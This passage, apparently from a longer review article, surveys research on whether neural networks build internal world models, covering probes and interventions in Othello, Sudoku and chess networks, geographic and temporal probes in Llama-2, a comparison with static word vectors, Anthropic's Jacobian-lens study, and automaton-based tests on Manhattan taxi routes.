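The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks. They got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained ones didn't come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained networks represented the board in a nonlinear form.

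To test whether the network used this representation, they changed the contents of one square in it. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new contents, then let the network continue. Changing one layer was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, presumably from information elsewhere in the network, so they repeated the change over five successive layers.

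If a position had N legal moves after the change, the researchers took the N moves the network rated most likely and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, they changed the activations to represent a position that legal play can never reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because no training game could have contained those positions, yet the network still predicted the moves that the rules would allow.

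### Mine and yours

The nonlinear form depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. In the seventh layer, linear probes got 99.6% of squares right with these labels and 74.8% with black and white labels. Guessing the most common contents of each square at each point in the game got 61.8%.

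A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Working out whether a disc is black from these two facts takes a nonlinear probe, as does working out whether the key and the desk are in the same place. So the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues found real information, but they also did a step of the computation themselves.

One would also choose the labels "mine" and "yours" by considering what the network has to predict. If someone swapped the colours of all the discs and also whose turn it was, the same squares would be legal, now and for the rest of the game. Black and white matter to a person looking at the board, but Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network when choosing what to look for.

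The linear code made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer, whereas the older method made many small adjustments. Flipping a disc with the new method left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 with the older one. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

They also traced part of how the network builds the board. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In the first layer, it carries forward information about which squares the players have used, and a probe applied just after that step separates empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention units draw information only from moves by the player about to move, others only from the opponent's. The network also represents which discs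 the latest move flipped. It has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't be replaying the game one move at a time.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes could first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the moves right at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern held even when only 90% of the board had to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a cruder rule may often be enough to predict the legal moves. Yet changing the board representation in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as the rules required, with 0.11 errors compared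 with 1.99 without the change. The network seems to use both a shortcut and the board representation. Researchers disagree about how much of such a network consists of shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues intervened on the network using the probe that combines one vector per square with one vector per kind of contents. To change a square, they replaced the vector for its old contents with the vector for its new contents. The network's predictions then matched the altered board with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried a range of intervention strengths for each test position, which makes success more likely. They also found that the vectors for the 64 squares, plotted in three dimensions, preserve the order of the board's rows and columns.

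Lee and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of a shared structure than the difference in parameter counts makes it seem. The three scores for each square become probabilities that sum to 1, so only the differences between them matter, and two directions per square are enough. A linear probe written that way would need about 65,500 parameters instead of 98,304, compared with 56,582 for Lee and colleagues' probe. With 64 dimensions for squares and two for contents, their kind of probe can reproduce any set of linear probes exactly, so its success at that size is not evidence of a shared structure. The evidence is that 52 dimensions for squares were enough for 99% accuracy, a modest reduction from 64.

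### Other networks and other rules

The first hints came from a 2021 study in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess records and inferred from its moves that it was tracking the board. They did not examine its activations. Li and colleagues took their idea from this study. In 2024, Karvonen used probes to find a representation of the board inside a chess-playing network.

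Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the Othello result depends on the choice of network. They trained seven models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on game records. With the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, and the versions without earlier language training made errors in 2.8% to 5.5% of cases.

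They also report "up to 99% accuracy" in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they take this to mean that a model trained on Othello can find the right positions on a board without being given any. But the unsupervised scores they tabulate compare two models' activations with each other, not with boards. They took the final-layer activations on Othello games and searched for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without telling the algorithm which activations matched. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%.

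A high score means that two models organise games in a similar way. Two models that relied on the same shortcut would also match, so a high score doesn't show that either represents the board correctly. Yuan and Søgaard compared models that had each seen only 20,000 games. The highest score, 97.2%, was between BART and Mistral on random games, but after that much training BART's predicted move was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as stronger evidence than the earlier probes and interventions. The results extend the finding about legal moves to more models, but the interventions are more direct evidence for an internal board.

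In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) examined what happens when one network has to learn two sets of rules. They invented variants of Othello and trained each network on two games, with 20 million records of each. In one variant, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. Another variant removes trapped discs from the board, uses a different starting position and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. The records aren't labelled with the game being played.

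The networks predicted both games almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues trained separate probes for each game, then used the probes from one game to change the networks' representation of the board in the second. This worked nearly as well as using the second game's own probes, even for the variant with removed discs. The networks had therefore learned to represent the board in largely the same way for both games.

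A third variant kept the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambled the tokens for the squares, so that the token for D3 might stand for G7. The probe directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation of one set of directions, the similarity was 0.98. Such a rotation can also bring random vectors to a similarity of 0.68, but Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a rotation would carry over to the network's predictions. They learned one rotation from the network's activations on a set of training games. Then they gave the network new games in the ordinary notation and rotated its activations partway through the network. It predicted the correct moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last. The board representation was thus the same in both notations apart from a rotation, which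 is hard to explain if the network had only learned which tokens tend to follow which.

When a list of moves is legal under two sets of rules, the problem is similar to the one with the two-state machine. The network should weight each game's legal moves by the probability that it is the game being played. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and the variant with partial flips, a probe could read that probability with about 90% accuracy from the fifth layer on. Chawla and colleagues then pushed a few components in the fourth and fifth layers towards one game or the other. Among moves that only one of the games allows, ordinary Othello's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 or fell to 0.01, depending on the direction of the push.

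The network did not keep both boards when one game was very unlikely. Of 20 million random games played under the rule that removes discs, only about 19 would still look like ordinary Othello after ten moves. On longer lists of moves that are legal in both games, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the disc-removal board with only 67%. Dropping the disc-removal board barely worsens the network's predictions, because that board would almost never be useful.

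### Sudoku and the choice of what to probe

The Othello and chess probes test one square at a time. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) shows that this can be the wrong way to probe a network. A Sudoku puzzle has 81 cells, and each row, each column and each of nine 3×3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training text listed the clues and then the steps of a program that fills in the digits it can deduce, guesses when it runs out of deductions, and withdraws guesses that fail. The network correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

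They probed the activation at the end of the clues, before the network had filled in anything. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were right about 80% of the time at best. Probes for whether a given digit could still go in a given cell were perfect in the fourth to sixth layers. So were 243 probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box.

The directions for the possible digits combine the directions for rows, columns and boxes. Suppose the direction for "3 can go in this cell" were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells in the same row but different boxes would then share one of the three parts, and their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.33. For cells that share both a row and a box, it would be 0.67. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost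 zero for cells with no row, column or box in common.

A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe can compute whether a digit is allowed by adding up three facts. It can't compute which digit a filled cell holds in the same way, because the cell's row, column and box may all contain a 7 even when the cell itself holds a different digit.

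The rules explain why the network would favour rows, columns and boxes. The legal next moves depend on which cells are empty and which digits each row, column and box already has. Once those are known, it doesn't matter which cell of the first row holds the 7. As in Othello, the facts that probes could read perfectly were the ones that matter for what comes next, even though a person would more naturally describe the grid cell by cell.

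The perfect scores alone are limited evidence of what the network learned, because a linear probe on a tally of the clues would also score perfectly. Valid clues put a 7 in any one row at most once, so counting the clue tokens that do so gives the answer, 0 or 1. The 2025 definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count such a representation as learned, because an equally simple function recovers it from the input. The same tally also gives the digit in every filled cell, but a probe recovers those digits less accurately from the network's activation than from the tally. The gap between the two kinds of fact is the interesting finding, because it shows what the network kept in an easily readable form.

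A tally of tokens would also be wrong after the program withdrew a guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow took probes trained at the end of the clues and applied them to every later step. The probes' yes-or-no answers got steadily less accurate as the grid filled up, because their fixed thresholds no longer suited a fuller grid. But in the fourth to seventh layers, their scores still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly.

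To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers took 300 positions in which it was about to place a certain digit in a certain cell. They changed three components of the activation to indicate that the digit was already in that row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. This is limited evidence, because the top prediction also changed in at least 95% of cases when they made the change in the earliest layers, before the representation had settled into its later form. The middle layers provide stronger evidence, because after changes there, the new top prediction was still a valid move on the original board about three times out of four.

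In later experiments, they found attention units that concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already there. Disabling one of these units made illegal digits more likely in its own area and slightly less likely in a comparable area elsewhere. In the last layer, they found 91 individual numbers that each become large when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. They then took 1,000 positions with two such cells and disabled the numbers for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit there fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell hardly changed. These results give an unusually complete account of how a network gets from a state to a decision. The middle layers rule out digits, and the last layer picks a cell where only one is left.

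A probe may score poorly because the researcher chose the wrong way to describe the state. A researcher who had probed only for black and white, or only for the digit in each cell, would have underestimated what these networks represent. But someone who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that a probe can read, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers can use the rules of the game to choose which descriptions to try, and interventions to check whether the network uses the one that worked.

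### Small networks in closed worlds

All the networks examined for an internal board were small, and each was trained on a single domain. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 squares. Every token in its training data was a move in a legal game, and the moves always determined the position completely. Ordinary text omits most of the facts about a situation, and some of what it states is false. Shai and colleagues note that for realistic domains such as language, a full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the activations have, so a network could hold only a compressed version.

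The amount of data also matters. When Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 from scratch on 2,000 random Othello games, 49.2% of its moves were illegal. The figure fell to 26.8% with 20,000 games, 10.4% with two million, and below 0.1% with the full set of more than 20 million. Few situations that people write about have nearly that many complete and accurate records. Pretraining on text usually didn't help. With 200,000 games, Flan-T5 made illegal moves 45.0% of the time with pretraining and 21.2% without it.

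## Do models trained on ordinary text represent the things the text describes?

Newspapers may print a town's name thousands of times without giving its latitude. If a model trained on those newspapers still represents the latitude in its activations, it has inferred the latitude from indirect evidence, such as the rivers, dialects and football clubs mentioned alongside the town.

### Places and dates

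In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Meta's open Llama-2 models. They collected names of places, people, artworks and news events, and ran each name through the base models with no other text. They saved the activation at the last token and fitted linear probes, with a penalty on large weights, to predict each name's latitude and longitude or its date. The table gives R² on names not used to fit the probes.

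| Names | Number | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books since 1950 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
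| *New York Times* headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. The Pythia models, another open family, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia's training data had 300 billion tokens and Llama-2's had two trillion. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

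These scores show that a probe can decode the coordinates, but not that the model has a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark explain why. Suppose the activations contain one number per country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could learn to add 46 for France and subtract 25 for Australia. It would then predict latitudes quite well, even though the model had only sorted places into countries and the geography came from the labels used to fit the probe.

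To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one whole country left out and then predicted the locations of places in it. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the share was 0.071 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probes tended to put the left-out country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geography is in the model and that the probe only converts it to human coordinates. They concede that a hierarchy of regions that cut across borders could produce the same result.

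About a quarter of the worldwide place names also included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", which indicates roughly where the place is. Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's name. But attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to the last token, where the probe reads the activation.

They have some evidence that the model uses this information. They searched for single units in the network whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found one in the 7-billion-parameter model that had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They then gave the model prompts saying that a certain work "was written in 19" and held the unit at different values. The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book, though three prompts are a small sample.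 The unit also seems to affect more than dates. Of the ten predictions that suffered most when they switched it off, only two were digits of a year, and most of the others were parts of titles. Switching off another unit, which tracked location, did the most damage to predictions of climate codes for tropical towns.

Gurnee and Tegmark claim to have found only "basic ingredients of a world model". Cities don't move, so a map of them doesn't show how a state changes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected even to this weaker conclusion in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results but argued that a correlation with space or time is not a causal, semantic model of either.

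### How much word associations can explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this kind of objection using static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that summarises which other words tend to occur near a given word. Software computes it once from a large body of text, and it stays the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. A second set had one vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name had different vectors. The table covers the names that have an article vector. GloVe is a standard set of word vectors from 2014.

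| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz looked for the words that make this possible. Eastern place names have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western names to those of "ucla" and "purdue", and southern names to those of "mozambican" and "dengue". The similarity between such a word and a place's name can correlate with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

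R² can also be high here even when predictions are coarse. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, knowing only the century would give an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A model could therefore score 0.88 by sorting places into countries fairly well, without representing where they are within each country. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

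Other results in the two studies are more favorable to the models. Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Its predictions had within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, well above the original probe's. The original probe probably did worse because differences between countries are so large that fitting a probe to the whole world gives little weight to differences within them. Removing the word vectors' contribution as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain information about where places lie within a country, and most of it is not in the word vectors, at least in linear form.

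Gurnee and Tegmark's results for American places, which Barenholtz did not analyse, support this. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.799, and country labels can't help because all the places are in the same country. State labels could help, but when Gurnee and Tegmark left whole states out of the probe's training data, the share of other places predicted closer to the true location rose only from 0.144 to 0.192. The article vectors also matched Pythia's R² on coordinates but were less precise, with a median error twice as large.

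Neither the language models nor the static word vectors in Barenholtz's comparison passed a harder test, which left whole continents or periods out of the probe's training data. With a continent missing, the overall R² for places on it was negative, at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. The longitude score is the weaker evidence against a world map, because longitude runs in a circle. Even if a network stored every place correctly as a point on a globe, a linear formula fitted to the other continents would put Chicago somewhere in Asia. Latitude runs along a straight axis, so the failure there is better evidence against a single map with one north–south direction for the whole world. With whole periods left out, R² for year of death was 0.19 for Llama and below zero for the static vectors, so the models generalised slightly where word associations did not.

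Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on new names, can't distinguish a world model from word associations, but doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The article vectors had two advantages, since they came from the same encyclopedia as the place names and each was already matched to the right place or person. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the model that produced Gurnee and Tegmark's best scores.

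### Why word counts contain a calendar

It may seem odd that counting neighbouring words produces anything like a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it mathematically. They start from a table with one row and one column for each word, whose entries are approximately

M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

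P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The entry is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Common methods of computing word vectors amount to keeping the strongest patterns in this table.

Take the part of the table for the twelve months. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the time between them, so the entry for April and June is about the same as the one for October and December. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the patterns in any such table are waves. If month m sits at the angle θ = 30° × m, its vector is proportional to

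(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²))

Here σ, in units of half a year, measures how slowly the association fades as months get further apart. The formula for aₙ is exact only in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The first two numbers put the months on a circle in calendar order, and the later pairs add smaller ripples. If σ is 1, the second pair is about half as large as the first.

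Years don't wrap around, so by the same argument they should form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up the waves, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a curve to the release dates of songs, books and films in Llama-2-7B.

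They also deleted every sentence containing two months and recomputed the word vectors. The circle remained in vectors of moderate length. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, as it presumably does for "snow" and "harvest", and each month's associations with those words are enough to place it on the circle.

This makes the contrast between "superficial statistics" and a model of the world less sharp than either side of the dispute suggests. Word counts alone are enough to produce the circle, but the counts have that form because the year has seasons, and a system that compresses them recovers the calendar. This doesn't show that the system can use the calendar, though Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that a circular code may help a model work out, for example, which month comes five months after November.

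### Facts that belong to one passage

Averaging static word vectors discards word order. "Ann moved the key from the kitchen to the garage" and "Ann moved the key from the garage to the kitchen" contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical, although the key ends up in different places. A probe that identifies the key's location correctly in both cases must be using information the model computed from word order.

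Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, which found that a linear probe can read an entity's changing properties and relations from a model's activations at different points in a text. They also cite work by Abdou and colleagues and by Patel and Pavlick, which found that language models' representations reflect the structure of colours and spatial concepts. The colour and spatial results concern fixed relations between words, so the word-vector objection applies more directly to them than to the findings on changing properties.

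The objection also applies to some facts about the characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, predict which emotion a character feels, even when the story never names it. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written from the same instructions. Averaged word vectors predicted the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues' example for "desperate" describes a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and whose wife has left him. It never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that usually accompany it.

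Decoding an emotion from stories like these therefore doesn't establish that a model tracks the character. Barenholtz points to two parts of the original study that word vectors can't reproduce. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues varied one quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording almost constant. In the other, they changed the activations along the emotion directions, which changed the model's outputs.

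The language models' advantage over word vectors is clearer with descriptions of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in each of 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Barenholtz measured the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control sentence, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.85 to 0.88 for word vectors and 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. When the control sentences described intense positive experiences, the chance was only 0.66 to 0.71 for word vectors, while Tagliabue and colleagues report that every language model separated the two.

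### A fact the model works out on the way to an answer

The clearest evidence that pretrained models use such facts comes from a study of unspoken steps in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined several Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. If someone changes an activation slightly at one layer, the final layer's activations change too, at the same position and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix describes how. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in a thousand passages resembling pretraining text. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

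scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation, J is the averaged matrix, norm is a rescaling step, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores. A high score for "spider" means that, on average across many contexts, an activation like this one makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable. The lens needs no labelled examples, so a researcher doesn't have to guess which fact to look for. But in its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can name.

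One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly in the middle layers. To test whether the model relied on it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, components of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

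They repeated this with 50 prompts that each need one unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the models use the unspoken fact.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To rule out this simpler explanation, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network. They also followed a calculation with two unstated intermediate steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the lens ranked "21" highest first, then "42" in later layers, and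 "49" only in the last few. Separate interventions confirmed that these were the depths at which each number mattered.

Another experiment tested whether the same swap would work across different questions. In prompts about France, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way for every question. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Several different computations can therefore use the same representation, but even the stronger swap failed in almost half the trials. Failures were most common when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens.

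The study also bears on how much to trust probes. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built an ordinary probe direction for the unspoken concept from examples, then split it into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also prevented that swap from altering the lens part. Most of what the probe read was of little use to the model for this purpose, much as Tiwari and colleagues found for a probe of truth.

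### When a readable fact makes no difference

Whether a model uses a fact can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. In the lens, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences.

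Across eight passages, the contrast was nearly perfect for the questions and the continuations. A possible weakness is that the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. This left the activations over the passage unchanged, and the model may have relied on those to continue the text.

A second experiment avoids this by making the swap at every position. The model had to continue text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. It broke the new lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line instead, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently represented the count in both cases, so a researcher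 relying on the lens alone would have missed it in the first.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. This hardly affected the model's ability to classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer stated in a passage. On ordinary documents, most predictions changed little. Those that did change depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model produced a fluent but generic continuation.

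The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that something in the models functions similarly, but they don't claim that the models reproduce the brain's architecture or take a position on whether the models have subjective experience. They also say the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the representations. For example, swapping number words worked poorly, and they can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form that doesn't correspond to the number tokens.

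Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda also worked on the linear code in Othello-GPT. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

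## Are these representations coherent models or collections of rules of thumb?

A language model may represent and use many facts without having a world model in the strongest sense, one coherent enough to carry over to new tasks. It may instead have learned many rules of thumb, each reliable in the situations it came from. Either kind of network could predict well, and a probe could read many of the same facts from both. They should behave differently when the task changes, so sceptics have looked for small changes that would make a collection of rules fail but not a coherent world model.

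### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A finite automaton describes a simple world mathematically. It has a finite list of states, a list of symbols, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. One state is the start, and every illegal symbol leads to a dead-end state. Board games fit this description, with positions as states and moves as symbols.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a network trained on sequences from such a world as recovering the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. A network meets this standard if it is always right about which symbols can come next, but one that is right almost every time may still be far from meeting it.

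Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and they continue until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless the column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, and the share of states with no full column is

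(1000/1001)⁷ = 0.993

Any column the program picks in those states is legal, so it makes legal moves in more than 99% of states without any information about the board.

The program succeeds because different positions can allow the same moves for a long time. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states in the smallest automaton describing a world, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that are legal on both, so a test of the next move alone would miss the difference between them.

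They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. Sequence compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction tests whether, given two histories that lead to different states, the network detects the continuations that are valid after only one of them. The random program treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly and fails the distinction test completely.

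### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and represented the street network as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training text gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

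They trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. All the networks produced valid routes for at least 96% of new origin-destination pairs, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. In the table, a perfect network would score 1 on both compression and distinction. The distinction score is the share of true differences that the network detected.

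| Training routes | Legal next turn (%) | Intersection read by a linear probe (%) | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe could usually identify the taxi's location, but the turns that the networks allowed from there often depended on how the taxi had arrived. The network trained on random walks scored perfectly on the compression test when Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead, but it failed for half the states when they checked longer continuations. The test is strict because a network counts as allowing a continuation only if it gives every turn a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure.

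Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route could not be followed without it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and some that would have to pass over other streets. About 20% of the routes were invalid, but scattered errors at that rate would not fully explain the distortion. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

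Next, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
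| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path training texts averaged about 40 tokens. At a detour rate of 1%, only about a third of routes that long would include a detour, and about a third of all routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have made most of the affected routes fail.

The random-walk network was larger than the shortest-path network and had far more training data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million. But size and data can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, yet it coped with detours no better than the shortest-path network did. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such paths gets almost no examples of recovering from one, while random walks wander in all directions.

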